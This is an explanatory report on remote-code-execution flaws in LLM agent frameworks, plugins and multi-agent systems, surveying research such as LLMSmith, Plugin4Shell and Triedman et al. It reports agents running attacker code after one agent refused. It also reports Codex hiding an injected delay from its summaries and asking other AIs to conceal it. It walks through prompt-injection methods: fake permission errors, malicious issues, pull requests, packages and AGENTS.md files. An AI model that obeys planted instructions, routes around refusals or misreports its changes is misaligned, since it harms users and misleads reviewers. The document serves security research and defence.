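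It seems fair to hold makers responsible for the limits they advertise and deployers for the risks they knowingly switch on. When code runs by default and the warning is in the documentation, the researchers have the better argument, because makers could easily have required a flag, and the deployers who most need the warning are the least likely to have read it. The maintainers' point that they don't know the deployment also supports a cautious default. A developer with a private laptop can loosen a cautious default with one line, but the wholesaler would have to know that a permissive default needed tightening.

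### One report, four vendors

In September 2026 the security company AIR published a flaw in four coding agents, whose vendors responded in different ways. The flaw concerned plugins, which are add-ons that users install from online marketplaces. A marketplace reviews a plugin and then "pins" it by recording a commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of the version it reviewed. The agent should install only that version, even if the plugin's author later turns hostile.

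According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit ambiguous names in git, without involving the model, so that the agent installed the attacker's code while the pin still appeared intact.

*Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, a Help Net Security article based on AIR's account, reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background unless the user turns this off. This default made the flaw worse because, when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the attacker's code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before and had done nothing since.

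AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by the time AIR published on September 17, but Microsoft had released none for Copilot. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its site does not allow branches (named lines of development) whose names imitate a hash. The researchers countered that Copilot also supports repositories on other sites.

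Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, and it directed users to a newer agent, Antigravity, which has no such pinning system. Users still need some protection against plugins that change after review, which pinning was meant to prevent.

The work needed for the repair does not explain the different answers. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line repair that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. GitHub relied on a rule at its own site, although the missing check was in the agent. AIR accepts that a marketplace could block part of the attack by taking plugins only from sites with such a rule, but this would not protect Gemini CLI, where the attack works differently.

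AIR has a commercial interest because it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. It calls Plugin4Shell the AI agent ecosystem's first supply-chain vulnerability, meaning the first in the channels that deliver add-ons to agents. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier report that attackers could take over the repositories behind 925 add-ons already in use. AIR's figure of 134,000 affected agents also comes from that earlier work. The figure suggests that an attacker could get into a position to use the bypass, but it is not a count of victims. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the flaw was real.

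Responsibility is easier to assign for Plugin4Shell than for smolagents' local executor. The marketplace had reviewed and pinned the plugin, and the user had installed it as the vendors intended. The vendors had advertised a limit that did not work, and no deployer had switched off any protections.

### Who patches, who is warned and who pays

Makers who accept responsibility for a flaw can fix every installation that updates with one release. If they leave it to deployers, each deployer has to learn of the problem and build a container or restrict a key. For some flaws, nobody takes responsibility. Existing copies of Gemini CLI will stay exposed as long as people use them. *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records a flaw that an incomplete fix left in smolagents' local executor and notes that the vendor did not respond when contacted.

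A patch may also miss copies of a default that now belong to the deployer. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes attacks that could take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through a single malicious GitHub issue (a public note about a bug or request). All three vendors released mitigations, but organisations that run similar default configurations may still be at risk.

Whether a problem gets a CVE also affects who hears about it. Many companies use scanners that check the packages in their software against databases of known vulnerabilities, so a CVE can trigger an alert at a company whose developers have never read the platform's security page. A paragraph in the documentation reaches only those who look for it.

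Vulnerability databases sometimes list flaws without the maintainers' agreement. Snyk, a security company, lists a pickle flaw in smolagents even though the bug-bounty programme rejected the report as out of scope. GitLab's database gives a pickle flaw in the library the highest severity, 10, and lists no solution for versions up to 1.23.0. A developer who receives that alert has to change how she uses the library or stop using it. The severity score may not help her decide how urgently to act. INCIBE's entry for CVE-2026-4963, for example, rates the flaw low, medium or high, depending on the version of the scoring system.

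How a flaw is classified determines what the researcher who reports it is paid. In 2024 LangChain distinguished vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility" and paid nothing for bugs in its experimental package. huntr's list of LangChain reports from that year shows $125 for a flaw that let an attacker crash a program, while a report of prompt injection leading to code execution was closed as "informative". LangChain's current terms are less sweeping. Its *Responsible Disclosure* excludes prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability", so a researcher who can show a working attack may still qualify. The bounty programme generally excludes findings that appear only in "deliberately insecure setups", so a researcher may have to argue that a default setup isn't one.

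Vendors can value closely related findings differently. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how one research team extracted keys from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first called the finding a known "architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500.

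None of these payments goes to the deployer, whose keys and files are at risk. If an attacker used the two-line chat page to steal the wholesaler's customer records, a later finding that smolagents was at fault would not undo the theft. The wholesaler therefore has reason to contain the agent even if it believes Hugging Face should have done so.

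## Which flaws have been found in frameworks and applications?

In early 2023, LangChain included a calculator, LLMMathChain, that had a model write Python to answer questions and then ran it with `exec`, a function that runs a string as a program. A user could ask for a program unrelated to arithmetic, and the application would run it. The public catalogue lists this flaw, in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131, as CVE-2023-29374. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a prompt making the model generate the harmful code itself.

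That release and the models of the time are now outdated, but the calculator was a ready-made component, so any developer who built a public web page on it inherited the flaw. Researchers soon began to ask how many other functions in these frameworks had the same flaw, and how many public applications used them.

### Tracing calls backward from a sink

A developer who uses LangChain to answer questions about a data table calls one function, `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`. That function returns an agent, the agent calls a tool for running Python, and the tool calls `exec`. The developer sees only the first call in this sequence, known as a *call chain*, and the dangerous call to `exec` is in a different file.

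Liu and colleagues wrote a program, LLMSmith, that looks for these chains by working backwards from a sink such as `exec`, `eval` or `subprocess.run`. It searches the framework's code for files that contain the sink's name, then works out which functions call which in those files alone to find the function that calls the sink. It then searches for that function's name, and repeats the process until it reaches a function meant for outside developers or runs out of callers. Working forwards would mean following every call from every public function, and LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files at the time.

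Some calls are hard to find this way because Python can run an object's method without the method's name appearing at the point of the call, as happens when LangChain's agent starts its Python tool. To find these calls, LLMSmith checks which classes inherit from which and where the framework creates objects of those classes. It handled six of the eight hidden calls the researchers counted.

The program found 51 call chains in 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, an existing tool that analyses a whole project at once, found 13 and had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours.

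LLMSmith finds call chains from public functions to sinks, but it does not track whether an attacker's text can reach the sink intact, so the researchers checked each chain by hand. They could use 44 of the 51 chains to run code of their choice. The other seven failed because LLMSmith had confused two functions with the same name, an attacker could not control what reached the sink, or the framework had protection. Auto-GPT, for example, ran the code in a container.

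The chains were short, averaging two to six functions depending on the framework, and the longest had 12. A reviewer could have followed most of them in a few minutes, so the flaws probably persisted because few people had looked for them.

### Twenty flaws and thirteen CVEs

Liu and colleagues identified 20 vulnerabilities from these chains. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other let an attacker read and write files through PandasAI despite the library's restrictions on code. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The vulnerabilities were in ten frameworks, though summaries usually say 11 because they count Auto-GPT, in which the researchers found none.

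The researchers received credit for 13 CVEs, six of which had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. That is fewer than the 20 flaws, mainly because one CVE covers three LangChain functions that answer questions about tables, another covers two flaws in a library called Pandas-llm, and three flaws had no CVE when the paper appeared. Someone else had already reported one of the LangChain flaws.

Earlier versions of the work have smaller totals. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises the first preprint, which reported 13 vulnerabilities, 12 of them RCE, in six frameworks. By the time of Liu, Li and colleagues' *LLM4Shell* talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, the count was 15 vulnerabilities in eight frameworks, with 11 CVEs. All three versions average roughly two flaws per framework examined. The total grew as the researchers examined more frameworks,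 so the increase isn't evidence that frameworks became less safe over those months.

A count of flaws also doesn't reflect how many people use each framework. Pandas-llm had two flaws and 18 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they want to follow. LangChain had five flaws and about 81,800 stars, so nearly all the people at risk from these seven flaws would have been using LangChain.

### Telling execution from invention

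Researchers who test a public application without seeing its source code can't always tell whether its output came from running code or from the model alone. Liu and colleagues asked one application to print a few lines of a file and got a peculiar answer. After talking to the developer and reading the code, they learned that the application could not run code and the model had made up the lines.

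As a first safeguard, an application had to get two of the three calculations described earlier right. This was only preliminary evidence, because a good enough model might do the calculations without running code. The next test was to request a harmless system command, such as one that lists files, and check whether the reply matched the command's expected output.

The researchers then asked the application to contact a machine they controlled. A connection would show that the code had really run, whereas the model could have invented a convincing list of files. In the last test, the application had to download and start a *reverse shell*, a small program that connected back to the researchers and accepted their commands. A reverse shell gives an attacker lasting remote control.

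When a plain request failed, LLMSmith tried two kinds of workaround. One reworded the prompt to overcome the application's template or the model's refusal. The other changed the code to get past the interpreter's restrictions. Of the 16 applications on which the researchers achieved RCE, seven needed only a plain request, seven needed a reworded prompt and two needed altered code.

These results come from models released before 2025. A current model might well refuse some of the plain requests, so the split between seven and nine is now mainly of historical interest.

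### What happened to 51 applications

Liu and colleagues chose applications by searching GitHub for projects that used any of six functions they already knew to be vulnerable. They found 453 projects and searched their descriptions for web addresses where the applications might be running. After they removed irrelevant addresses and applications that did not work or did not use the functions, 24 remained.

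The researchers also looked for applications whose source code was not public. They searched two directories of AI applications for phrases typical of the open projects' descriptions, such as "data analysis" and "chat with", and found 136 candidates. Many required payment or a complicated registration, or had pages that did not load, so they kept 27.

| Outcome | Open source (24) | Closed (27) | All (51) |
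|---|---|---|---|
| Failed: application broken | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Failed: application cannot run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Failed: application restricts prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Failed: application protects execution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Failed: unexplained | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Exploited | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| – through RCE | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| – with lasting remote control | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| – with root access | 2 | 2 | 4 |

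The last three rows are subsets of the 17 exploited applications. The remaining application allowed SQL injection. *Root* is the administrator account on a Linux server and can read and change everything on it.

The 34 failures had different causes. Thirteen applications crashed or did not respond properly, and ten had no means of running code. Three limited what a user could type, so the researchers could not enter their own prompts. The two protected applications ran the model's code in the visitor's browser, so an attacker could control only their own browser. The researchers could not identify a cause for the last six, though they suspected undisclosed measures such as limits on queries.

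The published success rate is 17 out of 51 applications, or 33%. Twenty-three of the applications were broken or could not run code, so this attack could hardly have worked on them. Of the remaining 28, the researchers exploited 17 (61%) and achieved RCE on 16 (57%). Liu and colleagues do not report these last two percentages, which are calculated from their published counts. The number of working applications that could run code may be lower than 28, since some of the six unexplained applications may also have been unable to do so.

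The 61% is a better guide to how often this attack worked where it could have worked than the 33% is. Neither figure is an estimate for AI applications in general, because the researchers searched for known vulnerable functions, and applications that never run model-written code were unlikely to be in the sample.

The attacks succeeded on 58.3% of the open-source applications and 11.1% of the closed ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to access to the source code, which lets an attacker confirm that a flaw exists and plan a way around the defences. Their sampling probably explains part of it too, because they knew which functions the open applications called but chose the closed ones by description.

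Excluding applications that were broken or could not run code, the attacks succeeded on 14 of 16 open applications (88%) and three of 12 closed ones (25%). These percentages are again calculated from the published counts. The gap is still large, although 12 applications is a small sample and the researchers did not explain five of the nine failures in it. They gained lasting remote control through all three closed applications they broke into, and root access through two of them.

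### What an attacker could do to other users

An attacker who compromised the wholesaler's server could steal more than the wholesaler's own key. Liu and colleagues installed one of the vulnerable open-source applications on their own machines, to avoid disrupting the public version, and used RCE to edit its main program file. The edited application kept a copy of every visitor's model-provider key but otherwise worked as before, so a visitor would have had no reason to suspect anything.

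They also changed the answers the application gave everyone, and added a page telling visitors they had to download a file to continue. In a real attack, that file would contain malware. Editing the program affects everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas persuading a chatbot to misbehave normally affects only the attacker's own conversation.

The researchers reported all the flaws. Eight of the 11 framework teams replied within a day or two, though their fixes often took much longer. Some application developers added protections within two hours, but seven reports had received no reply when the paper went to press. The unanswered reports matter because fixing a framework doesn't update applications that are still online but no longer maintained.

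### Langflow and the route without a model

Langflow lets people build agents in a browser by connecting blocks, some of which contain Python written by the user. The editor sends this code to the web address mentioned earlier for checking. Liu and colleagues found that in version 0.2.7, code posted directly to this address could bypass the conditions meant to limit when `exec` would run it (CVE-2023-40977). They also found that a doctored project file could run code when Langflow loaded it (CVE-2023-42287).

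Checking code can also run it, depending on how the program does the check. Langflow's check included defining the functions in the submitted code. Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as the default values of its parameters, when it defines the function. Code that an attacker puts in one of those places runs even if nobody calls the function.

The same address appears in a second catalogue entry, CVE-2025-3248, which covers Langflow versions before 1.3.0, so the first entry evidently did not lead to a lasting fix. According to the second entry, an attacker with no account could run code on the server by sending a crafted request. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

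Neither attack on this address involved a model, so a developer who thinks agent security is only about prompts could miss a flaw like this. A login requirement or an ordinary firewall rule would have kept most strangers from reaching it.

Flaws like this are common in software for language models. Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-11394 in Transformers, a widely used Hugging Face library. A malicious model file could run code when the library loaded it, before the model produced any output.

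### Newer ways of searching

LLMSmith searched Python frameworks for functions that run code, and its results needed checking by hand. Newer tools cover more kinds of sink. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a different research group, presents one called AgentFuzz.

AgentFuzz is a *fuzzer*, a program that runs another program on many generated inputs and watches for problems. It is *greybox*, meaning that it can observe some of what happens inside the program during each run, and *directed*, meaning that it steers its inputs towards chosen places in the code. For an agent, the inputs are prompts and the chosen places are security-sensitive operations. LLMSmith analyses code to find possible paths to such operations, whereas AgentFuzz tries to reach them by running the agent on prompts. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* describes AgentFuzz as the first fuzzing framework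 for taint-style flaws in agents, in which untrusted text reaches a sink.

The work had led to 23 CVEs by the time the USENIX Security conference listed it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount one case in which an agent passed the model's reply to a template engine. Web developers use these engines to insert names or prices into a page, but the engines can also evaluate expressions written in the template. Because the agent used the reply as the template, a prompt could make the model write an expression that ran a system command on the server.

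A developer reviewing that agent might have searched for `exec`, found nothing, and concluded that the agent did not run code. The 23 CVEs should not all count as execution flaws, because the taint-style class also includes other sensitive operations.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TaintP2X*, take a similar approach to what they call "prompt-to-anything" injection. Their tool looks for taint paths, the routes by which untrusted data reaches a sink, and they report results from 75 open-source repositories. Developers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five of them. Like LLMSmith's call chains, a taint path is only a possible vulnerability until someone checks it. The seven confirmed vulnerabilities could involve any kind of sink that the tool covers, so fewer than seven may allow code execution.

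Dividing seven by 75 would not give a reliable rate of vulnerable projects, because one repository can contain several flaws and developers may not yet have answered other reports. A confirmed flaw in a repository endangers someone only if they deploy the code in a way that lets an attacker reach it, whereas Liu and colleagues attacked applications that were already running on the internet.

### How much of the record involves model-written code

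Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied flaws that were already public. Their 2025 paper, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), examines 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 software projects used to build and run language models.

Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed by huntr, a bug-bounty platform. Five security researchers classified the records by hand and judged 116 relevant to language models. These 116 form a dataset called LiLCVE. In 41 of them, an attack has to involve a model, a class labeled "LLM-in-the-loop". The other 75 are in software for language models but don't depend on what a model does.

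For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's public security advisories for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" and found 295 published between January 2025 and January 2026. They drew a random sample of 100 from the advisories for packages with a real or possible connection to language models, and two of the researchers labelled each one with OWASP's risk categories.

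| Study | Records | Closest count to model-written code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | 529 | 28 that involve untrusted model output of any kind | 5.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | 116 | 20 in which software runs code or an expression from a model | 17% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 | 24 labelled as code injection, with or without a model | 8.1% |

The percentages are calculated from the published counts, and they measure three different things. The 28 in the first row include model replies that became database queries or web pages. The 24 in the last row include cases where no model wrote anything, and exclude another 41 labels for command injection, which can also let an attacker run programs.

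The choice of denominator matters as much as the definition. The 20 flaws that Ma and colleagues found are 49% of those in which a model takes part, 17% of the LiLCVE set, and 0.7% of the 2,888 records they began with. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that model-written code is the main danger, or the last to argue that it's a distraction.

Most flaws in this software are of older, more ordinary kinds. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 130 of the 529 flaws are path traversal, nearly as many as the 133 injection flaws of every kind. In path traversal, a doctored file name makes a program open a file it should not. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error specific to language models.

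Ma and colleagues, by contrast, describe a distinct pattern, in which 65.9% of their 41 model-dependent flaws are injection or execution weaknesses. The two findings are compatible because the coding error, a call to `exec` on untrusted text, is decades old, but the way the text reaches that call has changed. Standard advisories record the error but have no field for whether a model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to read each advisory in their sample. They identified prompt injection in 18 of the 100. In seven of those 18, it occurred together with careless handling of the model's output and excessive permissions, the same combination that put the wholesaler at risk.

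### What the counts leave out

Public records are a poor measure of how common a flaw is, because they depend on who looks for flaws and what they gain by finding them. Of the 597 reports that Wang and colleagues examined before their final selection, 397 came from huntr, which pays for findings in AI software. A project may have many entries because its code was written carelessly or because it attracted many bounty hunters. Failed repairs also affect the totals. Wang and colleagues found repairs for 300 of the 529 flaws, and about 8% of those repairs did not work, which led to 34 recurrences.

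Severity scores are also a poor measure of harm. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of their model-dependent flaws are rated "critical", a far higher share than among ordinary flaws, though their paper gives the gap as about 30 percentage points in one place and 35 in another. Under the scoring rules, analysts who rate a library should assume a reasonable worst case for how people use it. A function that runs model-written code therefore gets a very high score on the assumption that strangers can reach it, even if most of its users work alone on their own laptops.

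The scores do reflect what an attacker could gain, so the flaws are worth repairing. Ma and colleagues tested whether coding agents could repair them, using 20 combinations of agent and model. The agents' first attempts were correct less often than on conventional flaws, by 10.8% on average. In tests, an average of 72.3% of the patches either blocked the attack or kept the software working, but not both. For example, an agent can easily block an attack on a calculator by making it reject all input, but then the calculator no longer works.

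None of these studies counts victims. Officials have confirmed that attackers used CVE-2025-3248, but this doesn't show how many servers they entered or what they took. For most of the other flaws, the public evidence is a researcher's demonstration. Real attacks may be rare, or companies may have missed them or not disclosed them.

The records also leave out most private applications, because CVEs describe software that other people install, such as LangChain or Langflow. If the wholesaler's developer wrote ten lines of her own code to pass a model's reply to `exec`, her application would have the same flaw as the 2023 calculator, but no catalogue would list it and no scanner would warn her.

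## How does text the user never wrote come to be executed?

Liu and colleagues attacked 51 applications by typing into them, which put the applications' owners and other visitors at risk. With indirect injection, the person typing is usually the victim, like the wholesaler's employee whose honest question brought a customer's note into the prompt.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) study attacks of this kind, assuming that the user and the agents are honest and that the attacker cannot prompt any of the agents. The attacker controls only text the agents will read, such as a forum post that the user asks them to summarise.

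A login page gives little protection against such an attack, because the person who triggers the code has logged in and is allowed to use the agent. The server records an ordinary request from her account. However, the attacker has to plant the text where an agent is likely to find it, and can't choose when an agent reads it. They also don't see the agent's reply, so they may never learn why an attempt failed.

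What an attacker can gain depends on whose machine runs the code. A programmer's coding agent often runs on her own computer with her permissions, so it may be able to use her keys for cloud services and publish software that other people install. This probably explains why so many of the cases from 2025 and 2026 involve coding agents.

### Who can write to what an agent reads

| Channel | Who can write to it | What leads the agent to read it |
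|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who runs a site or can post on one | The user asks it to look something up |
| Email | Anyone who has the user's address | The user wants a summary of her inbox |
| Shared and downloaded files | Anyone who can send her a file or get one onto her disk | The agent opens the file or explores the folder |
| Public code repositories | The owner; for issues and pull requests, usually anyone with an account | The agent sets up the project or reviews changes |
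| Packages that a project uses | The package's maintainers, and anyone who takes over their accounts | The agent installs the package or builds the project |
| Error reports | Anyone who copies a public key from the company's website | A programmer asks it to fix recent errors |
| Firewall logs | Anyone whose request the firewall blocks | An analyst asks it to review blocked requests |
| Results from other tools | Anyone who can write to the service behind the tool | The agent calls the tool |
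| Output of another agent | Anyone whose text that other agent has read | The agents work on a task together |

Far more people can often write to a channel than can read it. A company can keep its error reports private and still accept new ones from anybody, because the reports come from its website visitors' browsers. Even a request that a firewall blocks can deliver an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Cloudflare's firewall copies a blocked request word for word into its log, where an agent may later read it.

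The last row of the table makes the others harder to manage. When an agent reads a stranger's web page and reports on it, the stranger's influence reaches the next agent in a message from a colleague's agent or another part of the same system. Under the low-water-mark rule, that message is no more trustworthy than the page. The receiving agent cannot detect this unless the platform records where the message's content came from.

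### A false error message that redirects a group of agents

A *multi-agent system* divides a task among several agents, each with its own tools. One agent may browse the web, another may open files and a third may run code. In many of these systems an *orchestrator*, also a language model, reads the other agents' reports and decides which of them should act next. Dividing the tools this way protects less than it appears to. Triedman and colleagues found that an attacker could use the orchestrator to reach the agent that runs code through the one that reads strangers' text, even though the latter can't run code itself.

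Agents exchange both data, such as a file's contents, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide what to do next. In the simplest version of the attack, a user asks to see a file, and the orchestrator passes the request to the file-reading agent. The file begins with a fake permission error stating that the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. The attacker's code follows. The file-reading agent returns this text, and the orchestrator mistakes it for a real report of a failed step and asks the code-running agent to run the file.

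Every agent in this chain is trying to complete the user's task, and an orchestrator is useful in large part because it works around errors. Triedman and colleagues call the agents confused deputies because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a report from a trusted agent.

The tests covered three open-source platforms, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with as few changes to the default settings as possible. They included three of AutoGen's methods for coordinating agents. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task's progress, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024. CrewAI did not work with the Gemini models.

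In the main test, a malicious web page led the agents to download a file that would open a reverse shell. The researchers wrote the file in undisguised Python so that any properly working system should refuse it. They used three formats for the false error and two wordings for the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 trials per pairing of model and coordination method. They altered the code-running agent so that when it was about to run the attacker's code, it recorded the attempt and stopped.

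The table shows how often the web page led to execution. The last column is calculated from the four model columns.

| Platform | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Published average | Mean of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 67% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | 70% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 77% |
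| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 49% |

For AutoGen, the last two columns differ by up to 19 points. The published averages of 58%, 64% and 58% match the means for another test, in which the malicious file was already on the user's computer, and the averages published for that test match the means in the table above. Triedman and colleagues probably swapped the two sets by accident. If their figures for individual models are correct, malicious pages succeeded in 49% to 77% of trials on average, rather than the 45% to 64% they report.

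Both averages combine widely varying results. On MetaGPT, the same page almost always worked with GPT-4o and almost never with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In trials with files already on the computer, MetaGPT ran the code 8% of the time using GPT-4o and never using the other three models. AutoGen using GPT-4o ran it 87% to 97% of the time.

Some attacks failed because the systems had trouble reading web pages, not because they were cautious. When asked to read harmless pages, systems using the two Gemini models succeeded only 86% of the time. Magentic-One with Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the attacker's code slightly more often than it successfully read a harmless page.

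Three injection templates from earlier research led to execution in 0% to 1% of trials on the four set-ups where the researchers tried them. Planted text like the false error is an indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, although the researchers conclude that it is a new and separate class of attack. The older templates are more or less open instructions to drop the task, whereas the false error gives the model a reason to run code as part of it. Three fixed templates are also a weak comparison, because a determined attacker would have reworded them. The result is good evidence that a system can be vulnerable to a new injection even if it resists every one its developers have tried.

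The attack also worked in other forms, though less often. When a single page held both the false error and the code, AutoGen ran the code in 19% to 22% of trials. A screenshot of the malicious page, which contained no extractable text, succeeded in roughly a third of trials. The researchers also recorded a video of themselves reading the attack aloud, and the system that transcribed it occasionally opened a reverse shell.

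Triedman and colleagues tried a longer attack on CrewAI, in which the agents had to compile a profile of the user from stored personal data, download a script and send the profile away. The attack worked in up to 65% of trials, and usually more often with GPT-4o as orchestrator than with GPT-4o mini. They suggest that the more capable GPT-4o made the attack more likely to succeed because it was better at completing many steps in order.

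### Why one agent's refusal did not stop the system

When Triedman and colleagues asked the systems directly to open a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused in 72% of trials and never opened one. In the other trials, it hit an error or did something else, such as removing the dangerous part. With the malicious web page, GPT-4o ran the same kind of code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the platform. GPT-4o mini refused 86% of direct requests, but the attack through the page succeeded in 43% to 100% of trials.

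A direct request to give a stranger control of the computer reveals the whole harmful purpose to one model. In the hijacked system, neither the orchestrator nor the code-running agent receives such a request. The orchestrator receives a report of a failed step and a suggested remedy, and the code-running agent receives an instruction from the orchestrator to run a file that the user asked about.

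Sometimes an agent recognised the danger, but the system ran the code anyway. In one AutoGen trial, the agent responsible for writing code refused to write a reverse shell. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI trials, the coding agent added warnings to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

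Another CrewAI run began with an objection that running the file could be a security risk. The system created a harmless substitute and ran that instead. When this did not answer the user's question, the system went back and ran the real file.

When one agent in a multi-agent system refuses, its refusal is only a message and doesn't stop the other agents from acting. An orchestrator designed to work around obstacles may treat the refusal as an obstacle and try another route. Each new route gives the attacker another chance to succeed without having to plant another file.

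In one trial, a researcher playing the user asked AutoGen to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained several malicious ones. After finishing the task, AutoGen went on to explore the folder, found one of the malicious files and ran it.

These percentages describe models from 2024 and can't be applied to current ones. But newer products have shown the same misplaced trust between stages. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex could treat what an earlier stage had written as trusted context when several stages shared a workspace. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found this, attributes the weakness to the software around the model, where one decision that looks safe leads to the next.

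### Issues, pull requests and packages

A coding agent can read a stranger's text even when no other agent is involved. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, NVIDIA's red team presented an attack on programmers who work on a public project. The team set up a fake data-analysis library and posted an issue about it. The issue described a fault in a Windows feature that did not exist and gave a command to reproduce it. The command actually downloaded and ran the team's own program.

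A demonstration agent from Anthropic was asked to help with the open issues. It copied the command and ran it, which gave the team a reverse shell. Anthropic had released the agent with a warning about prompt injection and advice to use it only in an isolated environment. Cursor refused when given the same issue and told the user about the risk.

The team then moved the download from the issue to the installation script of a Python package, and opened a pull request that added the package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it fetched the changes and, to test them, installed the required packages. The installation ran the script, which gave the team a shell.

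Cursor had written only a routine installation command that a careful human reviewer might also have typed. The attacker controlled what the command did by choosing what was in the package. Anyone with a GitHub account could have posted the issue or the pull request. NVIDIA describes no fix to Cursor itself, but it recommends settings that companies can change and notes that Cursor can now run agents in containers on its own servers.

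Researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network have since shown that the repository doesn't need to contain any hostile code. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026), their example had ordinary setup instructions and a Python package that failed when first used, with an error message recommending a setup command. That command looked up an attacker-controlled DNS record and ran whatever text it held.

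Claude Code followed the instructions, hit the error and recovered from it as recommended, and the attacker got a reverse shell. As with AutoGen's orchestrator, the attack relied on the agent's readiness to fix problems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the AI Now Institute has demonstrated a related attack on Claude Code and Codex with models from 2026, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

In all these demonstrations, the researchers attacked projects they had set up for the purpose. Meged instead tested three vendors' own repositories, with the settings those vendors supply by default. He put shell commands in the description of a pull request. An automated agent read the description before any person did, got approval for the commands, ran them and posted the output on the same page, where he could read it. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets this way. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic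 patched each flaw he reported and paid him for it, but after each patch he found another way in. Google rated its related flaw 10, the maximum severity score.

### An instruction file that a dependency wrote

Many projects now include a file named AGENTS.md, in which programmers explain the project's conventions to coding agents. Agents follow these files by design, so anyone who can write one can instruct the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows that the makers of any package the project uses can do this.

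The red team wrote a small Go library that seemed only to repeat text. When the library ran, it checked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment and, if it found the setting, wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Otherwise it did nothing unusual, so a programmer who tried it on her own machine would have noticed nothing.

In the test, a user asked Codex to change a greeting in a short program. The new file contained instructions for Codex to insert a five-minute delay instead and to leave the delay out of its summaries. Codex followed the instructions and also added a code comment in which it asked other AI systems not to mention the delay when they summarised the change.

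According to an AI-generated summary that accompanies NVIDIA's post, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. The summary mentions no fix.

OpenAI has a point, because the attacker's library was already running code in the project's environment, as NVIDIA acknowledges, and could have edited the program directly. However, Codex was working in an isolated environment where the agent had no internet access, so a hostile library couldn't do much harm there by itself. The instruction file gave the library a way to affect what left that environment. The delay would arrive in a pull request from Codex, under a description of the greeting the user had asked for, and would run wherever the company later used the program. An unexplained edit made by the library would have had no such description. A reviewer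 who read the changed lines would still see the delay, so the extra risk depends on how many reviewers read only the description.

### Fake error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. If the wholesaler used it, each visitor's browser would send Sentry a report whenever the web page failed. The browser needs a key to send these reports, and Sentry expects companies to put the key in the page's code, where anyone can read it. Anyone who has the key can use it to send reports but not to read them.

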